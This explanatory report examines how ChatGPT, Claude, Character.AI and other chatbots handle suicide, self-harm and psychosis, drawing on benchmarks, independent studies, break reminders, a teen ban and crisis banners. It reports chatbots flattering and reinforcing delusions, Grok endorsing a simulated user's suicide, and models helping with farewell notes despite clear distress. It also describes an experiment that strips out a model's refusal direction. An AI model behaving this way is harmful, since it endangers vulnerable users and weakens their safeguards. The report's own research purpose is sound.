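OpenAI has published several easily confused percentages for these changes. For example, the numbers 39 and 52 appear in both the October 2025 and May 2026 posts with different meanings.

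| Result | Comparison | Test and judge |
|---|---|---|
| 77% to 91% of replies met OpenAI's guidelines | August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, suicide and self-harm | More than 1,000 hard conversations, scored automatically |
| 52% fewer undesired replies | October 2025 GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, suicide and self-harm | Clinicians' ratings of hard conversations |
| 39% fewer undesired replies | The same two models, psychosis, mania and similar conditions | Clinicians' ratings of hard conversations |
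| 50% gain in safe replies | Before and after the 2026 updates, suicide and self-harm | Long single conversations, OpenAI's internal test |
| 39% gain in safe replies | Before and after the 2026 updates, suicide and self-harm | Several separate conversations, OpenAI's internal test |
| 52% gain in safe replies | Before and after the 2026 updates, harm to others | Several separate conversations, OpenAI's internal test |

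The first row shows that failures fell from 23 to 9 in every hundred hard cases. These rates do not apply to all conversations about suicide. The company separately estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65 percent less common in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not publish the rate before or after, so outsiders cannot tell how many poor replies remain.

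The change was much larger for psychosis and mania, where the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 percent. The 27 percent was the score of an August version of GPT-5, tested two months later by new and harder standards. In August, OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, with over 25 percent fewer replies that fell short of ideal. Some of the rise to 92 percent may reflect the choice of test conversations. If OpenAI picked ones that its earlier models had already handled badly, the August version would score lower and the improvement would look larger.

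Clinicians' ratings are a useful check on automatic scoring, but the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71 to 77 percent of cases. If good and bad replies were equally common, two people guessing at random would agree half the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's range would then be roughly 0.42 to 0.54. An improvement from 77 to 91 percent therefore measures closeness to a standard on which experts only moderately agree.

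Judges seem to agree more when they answer narrower questions. In VERA-MH, a public test that the mental health company Spring Health developed, the judge answers up to 35 short, mostly yes-or-no questions. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that trained clinicians who used the test reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with one another, and that the automated judge agreed with them about as closely. The two projects used different conversations, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the disagreement at OpenAI came from asking for one overall verdict.

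The 2026 gains are harder to interpret than the 2025 ones because OpenAI gave no starting rate and didn't say whether the gains are relative increases or percentage points. A 39 percent relative gain could raise the share of safe replies from 30 to about 42 percent, or from 70 to about 97 percent. OpenAI also found that in ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them, which is reassuring about everyday use.

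### What independent tests found

Outside researchers have mostly tested chatbots with simulated users. One language model plays a person in distress, the chatbot under test replies, and another model scores the conversation against a set of criteria. This lets researchers run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad reply. But because a simulated user can't be helped or harmed, these tests can only assess the text of the conversation, not how the replies would affect a real person.

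The largest of these tests came from Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies how AI models behave. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It scored dozens of models on 14 behaviours. To help make the simulated users write more like real people, OpenAI and Anthropic had scanned real chats and given Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the chats themselves.

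According to Axios' *Study*, Transluce found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) cites earlier findings that older models reinforced delusional thinking in up to 82 percent of simulated conversations. OpenAI's claim of progress therefore has some outside support, and other companies' models improved too.

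The remaining failures usually involved requests that looked like ordinary tasks. Most models too readily helped with suicide-related fiction, farewell notes and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. They often urged the user to get support in the same reply. This is better than older replies, which were more likely to supply the material without any sign of concern. But the user still gets the material, and a test that only checked whether the reply offered a helpline would pass it.

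Requests for help writing a farewell note are difficult because many are innocent. Novelists write about suicide, and people with terminal illnesses write letters for their families to open later. Refusing all such requests would fail these people and prevent little, since anybody can write a farewell note without a chatbot. But a request like this is a chance to notice that the user may be in danger. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models weren't good at detecting distress in such cases and would still help with the task.

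Indirect cues are also a problem outside creative writing. The company Mpathic ran 300 role plays designed by clinicians and found that models handled explicit risk better than hints. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for help with a 500-calorie daily diet, where complying would be the wrong response. Mpathic's chief executive, Grin Lord, said that people seldom say they are at risk but show it through their behaviour over time.

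*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, examines how chatbots' replies change with the stage of a crisis. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each on six products, including ChatGPT's GPT-5.5. Half involved a simulated user with suicidal thoughts but no specific plan, and half a user with an explicit plan. A judge marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

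GPT-5.5 did better when the danger was greater. Five or more harmful behaviours appeared in 23.3 percent of its conversations about suicidal thoughts, compared with 10 percent of those about explicit plans. It fully recognised the risk in 98.3 percent of the conversations about suicidal thoughts and in all of those about explicit plans. The researchers warn that the judge may have reacted differently to more explicit material. Even so, the result fits the other findings in suggesting that ChatGPT's training works best when the risk is clearest.

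Across both stages, 48.3 percent of GPT-5.5's conversations contained at least one harmful behaviour, and 16.7 percent contained five or more. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had similar results, at 46.7 and 10 percent. Liao and colleagues describe the single lapses as isolated misjudgements. Companion apps such as Replika did far worse. The researchers also found that chatbots could recognise the danger and still reply unsafely. xAI's Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85 percent of its conversations, yet 82.5 percent contained five or more harmful behaviours.

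These percentages deserve some caution because GPT-5.5 was tested in only 120 conversations, and another OpenAI model judged them. Six experts reviewed the definitions of each behaviour but did not score the transcripts, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians would have found the same lapses. The simulated users wrote in a mix of language suited to Singapore, including the local variety of English, which may have affected the models differently.

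*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that concerning chatbot behaviour tended to build up from one exchange to the next, and that it rose fastest with psychosis and mania. The paper reports on SIM-VAIL, a test by Veith Weilnhammer of University College London and researchers at Oxford, Sydney and Microsoft AI. The test combined five conditions, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of at most ten exchanges.

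Newer chatbots were generally safer, except for the Grok models. The test used GPT-4o and GPT-5, both of which OpenAI has since replaced, so it is more useful for understanding why conversations go wrong than for judging ChatGPT in late 2026. Ten exchanges are also very few compared with the conversations in the two court cases. If risk grows within ten exchanges, a test that scores one reply at a time will miss it. Even these longer tests provide little evidence about what happens after several hundred.

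VERA-MH allows up to 30 turns and examines more closely than the others whether the chatbot asks about risk. Its 100 simulated users include 30 each at high, medium and low risk, and ten at no risk for comparison. The judge checks whether the chatbot notices possible risk and then whether it asks questions to clarify it, since the right response depends on how immediate the danger is. A chatbot could be kind and offer a helpline but still do badly if it never asks what the person meant. The other three criteria are whether it guides the person to human care, is supportive, and keeps to the limits of what an AI should do.

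All of these tests leave out parts of what a real user would encounter. Belli and colleagues, for example, score only the model's text and ignore pop-ups, timers and any human review. Their early simulated users also wrote several well-formed paragraphs per message and thanked the chatbot profusely, which few people in crisis would do. The researchers had to instruct later versions to write more naturally and to leave when the conversation stopped being useful.

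### Whether to be warm or distant

Some of the behaviour that makes a chatbot pleasant can make a crisis worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe a loop in which a person believes the neighbours are watching them and the chatbot treats the belief as reasonable. The person feels understood, elaborates on the belief, gets more agreement and becomes surer of it. Mania can follow a similar course, with the chatbot encouraging exciting plans while the user sleeps less and less. Telling a depressed user that it makes sense to withdraw from others may strengthen the hopelessness behind the withdrawal.

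In Brooks's transcripts, ChatGPT kept agreeing with him for nearly a month. A friend would usually have stopped after becoming tired, bored or worried, but ChatGPT had no such limit. This is the best argument for chatbots keeping some distance from users. Replies that are short, a little formal and quick to suggest talking to someone else reinforce a delusion less and give a lonely person fewer reasons to stay.

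The same evidence also shows drawbacks to keeping users at a distance. Someone who has just admitted to thinking about suicide may take a stock reply as a sign that they should not have said it. In the crisis-line research, callers who felt that the counsellor had listened reported better results. When OpenAI's support team sent Brooks a scripted answer, he asked whether anyone had read his email.

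*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examined refusal, the extreme form of distance. It tested eight models, most of them small, on about 3,200 social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, declined to engage or only referred the person elsewhere in more than a fifth of cases. Most of the others almost never did, but an automated judge found problems in a large share of their replies, most often inattention to what the person had written.

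The researchers then tried two ways of improving the replies. In the first, they told the model what kind of distress a post expressed. Refusals became rarer, but the replies did not become safer. At least one problem appeared in 56.7 percent of the replies OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave to Reddit posts, up from 39.4 percent. Some models stopped ignoring people but gave them inaccurate information, including irrelevant sources of help.

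In the second, they gave the model a protocol written with clinicians. It covered how to acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and help them reach support, with different instructions for different levels of concern. The share of problematic replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most also refused less. Combining the protocol with the description of the post improved the results in all 24 and left problems in 1.9 to 3.3 percent of replies to the Reddit posts.

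The researchers also intervened inside two of the models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average list for harmless instructions from the average list for harmful ones, which gave them a direction associated with refusing. When they removed the component along that direction during a conversation, refusals almost disappeared, but the share of problematic replies rose in five of six comparisons.

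Goel's team tested replies to single posts, used automated judges and did not test ChatGPT's current models. Their experiment still supports OpenAI's decision to write down what good replies look like. It also suggests that a classifier that only alerts the chatbot that a user may be suicidal could do some harm unless the chatbot has also learned how to respond.

Users' preferences complicate these changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in early August 2025, less than three weeks before the Raines sued, many people complained that the new model was colder and terser. Some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and by mid-August it had made GPT-5's tone warmer. Some of the same users objected again in September, when the new router began moving sensitive conversations away from the model they had chosen.

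Adam Raine had used GPT-4o, which clinicians later judged to give more undesired replies than the updated GPT-5 in every category OpenAI tested. The subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back may have been right that they had lost something valuable. A warm tone may help a lonely person who is not in crisis, and people may tell a chatbot more if they like talking to it. But their satisfaction doesn't show whether the replies were safe, because someone who is becoming delusional also finds agreement pleasant. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

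Treating tone and agreement separately removes much of the conflict. A chatbot can be kind to a frightened person without agreeing that the neighbours are spying, and it can refuse a dangerous request without ending the conversation. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes a test from April 2026 in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Two of the five models came close to this approach: GPT-5.2 would not draft a letter based on the delusion, and Claude urged the user to log off. Grok spoke in favour of the simulated user's suicide.

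A person convinced of a delusion may take even gentle disagreement as hostility and move to a chatbot that agrees with them. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that reducing one kind of risk could increase another. For example, a chatbot trained never to reinforce a delusion might become dismissive with someone whose frightening story is true.

In an invented case, a woman has told ChatGPT over several days that she isn't sleeping and that her sister would be better off not having to worry about her. She then asks for help with a letter to her sister "for when I'm not around", and wants it to be warm rather than sad. It would be a poor reply, though it would probably read as kind, if ChatGPT said it was sorry she was having a hard time, referred her to 988, and went straight on to write the whole letter.

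A better reply is shorter: "I'd like to understand what this letter is for before we write it. You said your sister would be better off not worrying about you. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If she says yes, ChatGPT can ask whether she has done anything to hurt herself today, as a Lifeline counsellor would, and then who could be with her tonight and whether she would call 988 now. If she wants to leave a letter in case an upcoming serious operation goes badly, she can say so, and ChatGPT can help her write it.

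## Break reminders, time limits and ended chats at OpenAI, Character.AI and Anthropic

A company can also act on how long a conversation lasts. Break reminders and daily caps are triggered by time alone, so they work even when the chatbot has failed to detect a problem. But because they don't depend on what the user has just said, they can interrupt someone at a very bad moment.

### The study of heavy use

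OpenAI's break reminder grew out of research on a voice feature. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that ChatGPT's advanced voice mode sighed and paused for breath, and that outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until late 2024, when its safety researchers ran two studies with a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

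*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness and dependence in more than 3 million real conversations, without anyone reading the text. It compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Power users' conversations generally showed more of these signs, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. The two groups differed much less in the 4,076 responses to a short survey, where only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed some of the most attached users.

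The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was an experiment. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

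At the end of the month, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. These links held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. The coefficient was largest for emotional dependence, at 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. Voice users did somewhat better than text users who spent the same amount of time, but this advantage faded with heavier use.

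The experiment is weaker evidence on heavy use than its size suggests. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. A bad month might have made someone both talk more and feel lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not separate the average changes over the month from the effects of holidays or the season.

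Few participants used ChatGPT heavily, either. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. By contrast, Allan Brooks's conversations ran to more than a million words in under a month. Neither study measured suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, so their results concern gradual harm.

Fang and colleagues suggested that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage them to see other people. Their own results complicate this idea, because heavy users with the neutral voice, the least supportive version, socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users who typed. A reminder from the app has the advantage of not changing the chatbot's manner.

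### From a shelved proposal to a pop-up

The study gave the safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The proposal stalled for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

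The colleagues had a point about the study, but a break reminder needs less evidence than a measure that locks people out, because it is easy to add and remove. OpenAI could also have tested the reminder by showing it to some users and not others, as it already did with new versions of the model.

OpenAI launched the reminder on August 4, 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows an example pop-up that says "You've been chatting a while" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* reported that users would apparently have to tap through the pop-up to continue, and compared it to Nintendo's reminders.

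OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how long a session had to be before the pop-up appeared, only that it would keep adjusting the timing. It described the trigger as session length, so someone who had spent three hours discussing reasons to die would see the same friendly question as someone working on a tax return. The pop-up doesn't mention a crisis line or another person. That is reasonable for a measure against overuse, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later listed the reminders, along with wider access to crisis lines, among the company's steps to support people in distress.

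OpenAI's launch post said that the company's goal was not to hold users' attention and that less time in the product was often a sign of success, but it also said that OpenAI tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Getting a dependent user to stay away for a week would conflict with that goal, but a break reminder doesn't, because someone who stops at midnight and returns at breakfast still counts as a daily user.

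In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent break reminders for teens who spend extended periods in ChatGPT. The following month, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which covers users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. These users get a reminder after 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window, according to ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). A short pause therefore doesn't reset the count. YouTube's optional reminder is more lenient, since its timer resets when the user closes the app or pauses a video for more than 30 minutes, according to Google's *Take a break reminder*.

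Teens or their parents can also set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. Unlike the break reminder, this setting prevents use, but a family has to turn it on.

OpenAI gives no figures in these announcements on how many people stop when they see a reminder, how soon they return, or whether they feel better. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media found the teen product failing in five key areas. Outside testers can judge how a product behaves, but only OpenAI has the usage data to show whether reminders lead teenagers to log off for the night.

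### Whether prompts and limits change behaviour

Online gambling offers the closest comparison. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths published a study of a slot-machine site that showed players a pop-up after 1,000 games in a row. The first version told players how many games they had played and asked whether they wanted to continue, and it led 0.67 percent to stop. A later version added that few people play for so long and that the chance of winning doesn't depend on the length of the session. It led 1.39 percent to stop, so about 99 in every 100 players still kept going. Chatbot users may be easier to interrupt than committed gamblers, though the people most at risk from long sessions may also be the most determined to continue.

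Compulsory limits have a mixed record. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. In 2023, David Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data covered players of all ages, which could have hidden a drop among minors, but teenagers may also have evaded the limit by borrowing adults' accounts.

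Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people a tool to limit their own future use of social media and similar phone apps, and use fell by about 16 percent. The result supports settings such as Quiet Hours when the teenager picks the times, since the decision is made while calm, as it is when someone names a contact in advance.

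OpenAI also includes reminders in ChatGPT for Teens that the chatbot isn't a person, and some laws now require such reminders. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders may be useless or even harmful. Most people who confide in a chatbot already know what it is, and some confide in it because it isn't a person who might gossip or judge them. Telling an isolated person that their one source of comfort isn't human could make them feel more alone.

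The MIT trial doesn't settle this argument. Participants who believed that the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them were more dependent on it by the end, which is a reason to correct the belief. But those who felt empathy for the chatbot were less lonely. Both findings are correlations from exploratory analyses. A notice about the chatbot's nature would have done little for Brooks, who already knew that he was talking to software. Correcting a specific false belief when it comes up seems more useful than repeating a general fact on a timer, and much less likely to hurt someone who has just said that nobody else listens.

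### Character.AI's path from a notice to a ban

Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional or user-made characters, went much further than OpenAI. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to his death. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Around the time of the suit, the company announced a notice for users who had spent an hour on the platform and a clearer disclaimer that its characters were not real people.

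A year later, Character.AI stopped relying on reminders for minors. On October 29, 2025, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by November 25. Until then, it would limit those chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Under-18s could still use the service to make things such as videos and stories. The company cited questions from regulators and news reports about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters worked perfectly. If a long, close relationship with a chatbot is itself dangerous, training the chatbot to give better replies can't fully solve the problem.

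The main objection was about how the change would feel to the teenagers it was meant to protect. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing the company, said it had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off emotionally dependent young users. There were earlier signs that this could be serious. Steven Adler recalled to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the companion app Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. In the OpenAI survey, power users reported slightly more distress than others at changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality.

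Character.AI tried to soften the loss of chat by gradually lowering its time limit, but this taper lasted less than four weeks. A longer one would have been gentler on dependent users, but it would also have kept all users under 18 in the kind of chat that the company had decided was unsuitable for them. The company could instead have given the heaviest users more time and a direct route to a counsellor, and cut off casual users at once.

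No public figures seem to exist on what these teenagers did next. Some may have spent more time with friends, while others may have moved to an app with weaker safeguards or claimed to be adults. Without such figures, it is unclear whether the ban reduced harm or moved it elsewhere. Character.AI could at least have counted how many users returned with a new birth date.

### When the chatbot ends the conversation

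In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. This was intended for rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, after Claude had repeatedly tried to redirect the conversation, or for users who asked Claude to end the chat. Anthropic's main reason was to protect Claude's welfare, though it was uncertain whether Claude has any. In tests, the model had shown what looked like distress at such conversations, and Anthropic saw letting it leave as a precaution with few drawbacks.

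Anthropic also instructed Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or another person. This puts the user's safety ahead of any interest Claude may have in leaving, but Claude has to recognise the risk first. A person in despair may be abusive, and a manic person may be relentless, so some chats that seem most suitable for ending should stay open. Wrongly ending a chat is less harmful than it might be, because the user can immediately start a new one or continue from an edited earlier message. However, a new chat may not contain the warning signs that appeared in the old one.

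OpenAI ends chats for a different purpose. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. OpenAI may also pause an account for a time after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This applies to all users, not only teenagers (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*). The rollout was due to begin within weeks. OpenAI promised regular safety reports but did not commit to publishing how many chats it ends (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

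Ending the chat stops ChatGPT from reinforcing an obsession, which matters if risk builds up from one exchange to the next, as Weilnhammer and colleagues found. It also removes a chance to calm the person down. Someone with psychosis who believes that his neighbours are plotting against him may talk for hours about attacking them first, but he is also frightened. Pausing his account would keep him from opening another chat, which makes the measure stricter than Anthropic's and a mistake more harmful. OpenAI handles police referral separately and intends it for threats that look imminent and credible, so a closed chat may be the only response that many of these users get.

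### Slow harm, acute crisis and one user at 2 a.m.

Long use can do harm gradually, through lost sleep, fewer friends and beliefs that grow stronger each time the chatbot agrees. Limits suit this kind of harm because no single hour matters much and a user loses little by missing one evening's chat. Limits may also help because ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so someone who stops and later starts a new chat may get a safer chatbot. But the pop-up doesn't suggest starting a new chat, and a user who returns to the old one continues with its whole history.

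One objection to ending a chat is that it may abandon a user in an acute crisis, when an hour can matter a great deal. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a system that immediately ends the conversation and shows a crisis number may not give adequate support by clinical standards, because how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. They add that for some people in crisis, a chatbot is the only help available at that moment. They also quote McBain and colleagues, who call such "hard stops" a possible missed opportunity.

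The objection has limits, because a chatbot that responds badly can do more harm by continuing than by stopping, and a user who never gets past the first message has not formed a bond for the company to break. Nobody has compared outcomes for suicidal users whose chats were cut off with outcomes for those whose chats continued. Still, a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts and then finds the screen locked could easily take it as rejection.

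Suppose a 17-year-old opens a chatbot at 12:15 a.m. after a breakup. She types almost nonstop until 2 a.m., when she writes that she doesn't want to be here tomorrow.

In ChatGPT for Teens, the break reminder appears at 1:45. If she takes the break, she may sleep, or she may lie awake with a thought she was about to tell someone. If she dismisses it, the outcome depends on ChatGPT's reply at 2 a.m. A second reminder at that point, asking whether this is a good time for a break, would be cruel, though unintended. OpenAI has not said in its announcements whether the app holds back reminders when its classifiers have flagged a conversation. If she has told ChatGPT that she is 25 and its age estimate also classes her as an adult, she gets the adult reminder, but OpenAI has not disclosed when that appears.

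If a teenager's parents have set ChatGPT's Quiet Hours to begin at 11 p.m., she can't start a chat after that. On most nights that is probably good for her. On a night when she is in crisis, she might text a friend or wake her mother instead, or she might do neither. Since she has written nothing to ChatGPT, OpenAI has no sign of the crisis and no reason to alert her parents.

Under Character.AI's first cap in November 2025, her two hours would run out at 2:15, 15 minutes after she spoke up, assuming the day's count began at midnight. Under the ban that followed, she would have no character to tell. With the ban, she would avoid being cut off in the middle of a crisis, but only if she had already got through losing the character she used to talk to.

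Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, so she shouldn't be using it. If an 18-year-old wrote the same thing, Claude should keep the chat open, even if she had spent the past hour swearing at it. OpenAI's rule on violence wouldn't affect her if she had talked only about herself. But if she had also spent an hour describing how she would like to hurt her former boyfriend, ChatGPT might close the chat before she writes the sentence about tomorrow.

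A company could avoid most of these outcomes by pausing reminders and time limits when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. The chatbot would ask about her safety and help her reach someone, and the app would bring the reminders and limits back once she was with that person or on the line to a counsellor. Some teenagers would discover that mentioning suicide gets them more time. They would get an extra hour of chat and some direct questions about their safety, which is a small drawback compared with locking out the ones who meant it.

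## Claude's crisis banner and referral to helplines

A user who writes to Claude about killing themselves may see a crisis line in Claude's reply, because Anthropic trains it to suggest human support, and in a crisis banner that can appear on Claude.ai, the company's own website and app. The banner doesn't alert anyone else to the crisis and leaves the chat open, so it avoids the main objections to time limits and ended chats, but it relies on the user to act on it.

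### From a message to a helpline

Anthropic described the banner in a December 2025 post. A classifier scans Claude.ai conversations as they happen for moments when outside support might help. Possible suicidal thoughts trigger it, as do fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's written protocol on suicide and self-harm also lists requests for advice on helping someone else in distress as a trigger.

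These triggers will catch many people who are in no danger, such as a novelist working on a chapter about a character's suicide. But some people describe their own thoughts as a character's, and a worried parent can use a helpline too. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, says the company would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who could use it. This makes sense for a banner, because a user who doesn't need it can dismiss it, and it has no consequences for their account.

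The banner lets the user chat with a trained person, call a helpline or look up services in their own country. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries. The app selects them by location, so users in the United States or Canada see 988, those in Britain see Samaritans and those in Japan see Life Link.

Anthropic doesn't send the helpline the conversation or any account information, so clinicians would call this a referral rather than a warm handoff. Withholding this information protects the user's privacy, but someone who has spent an hour explaining themselves to Claude has to start again with a stranger.

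Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. The plan is available in nine languages, and users can complete it step by step in about five minutes without an account. Anthropic recommends that users in crisis contact a helpline first and make the plan when they feel steadier, though they can also fill it in while waiting for a helpline to answer.

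The hospital patients in the safety-planning study had a clinician and follow-up. Koko's version has neither, so it may well help less, but it could still be useful to someone who would never phone a stranger.

Once a user has seen the banner, it does not appear again for about two hours. This keeps it from becoming a nuisance, but a user may need it again sooner. For example, someone might ask Claude at nine o'clock how to support a suicidal friend, dismiss the banner, and admit at ten that they were asking about themselves. Anthropic's help page mentions no exception for a more serious message, so this person may see only Claude's reply to the admission.

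### What the banner adds to the reply

A language model generates each reply anew, so it can leave out the helpline, bury it in a long answer or get the number wrong. The banner shows contact details checked in advance. It is also less affected when safeguards weaken over a long conversation. A user can persuade a chatbot to stop mentioning hotlines, but can't make the same request of the classifier that triggers the banner, because it doesn't take part in the conversation.

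Two safeguards should also fail together less often than either fails alone. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude's reply lacked a helpline in 10 percent of the chats that needed one, and the classifier missed 20 percent of those chats. If the failures were unrelated, both would occur in 2 percent of these chats. In practice they will overlap more, because a message too indirect for Claude to recognise may also be too indirect for the classifier.

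Crisis banners can fail to appear when they are needed. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) cites a test of a consumer health chatbot whose banner appeared in only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's post, protocol and help page don't give an equivalent figure for Claude. They also don't list psychosis or mania among the banner's triggers, so a manic user who feels invincible and never mentions death would probably not see one.

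People who use Claude through another company's app, which connects to the model through a programming interface (API), have less protection. Anthropic describes the classifier and banner only as features of its own consumer product. Users elsewhere also don't get the Claude.ai system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models in some respects, and largely dealt with this by updating that prompt. Anthropic also reported that the prompt improved how Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

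A company that builds on Claude can write its own instructions and add its own banner, and careful companies will. But users can't easily tell whether a company has done so, and some of them may be children. Although Anthropic restricts Claude.ai to adults, it also licenses the model to companies that may put it in products for younger people, as Common Sense Media's *Claude* points out.

### Anthropic's test results

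Anthropic published its most detailed figures in the December 2025 post. It ran the tests without the system prompt, so the results are closer to how the model behaves on its own than to what a Claude.ai user would see.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages involving clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
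| Real conversations that had already gone wrong | 36% | 73% | 91% |

*Share of replies or scenarios that Anthropic judged appropriate*

All three models did well on single messages, with very little difference between them. They refused harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, less than 0.1 percent of the time. Longer conversations were much harder. In these, Anthropic checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, and Opus 4.5 fell short in about one scenario in seven.

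For the last test, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and had a newer model continue them. The model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so it is harder for it to change direction. The result is encouraging for users whose conversations have already become dangerous. But older models wrote the earlier replies, so Opus 4.5's score of 91 percent measures how well it recovers from their mistakes, not how often it makes its own.

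More recent system cards mostly compare each model with the one before. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. The summary for Opus 5 describes that model's behaviour in longer conversations as in line with Opus 4.8, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable for reducing harm. Such comparisons can reveal a sudden decline, but they don't show how often the current model responds well. Anthropic has since released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

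### The written protocol

The protocol is a short public document of the kind California now requires from some chatbot operators. When Anthropic's software detects a crisis, the sequence ends with the banner and a supportive reply. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone reading the flagged conversation, contacting the user or alerting someone else.

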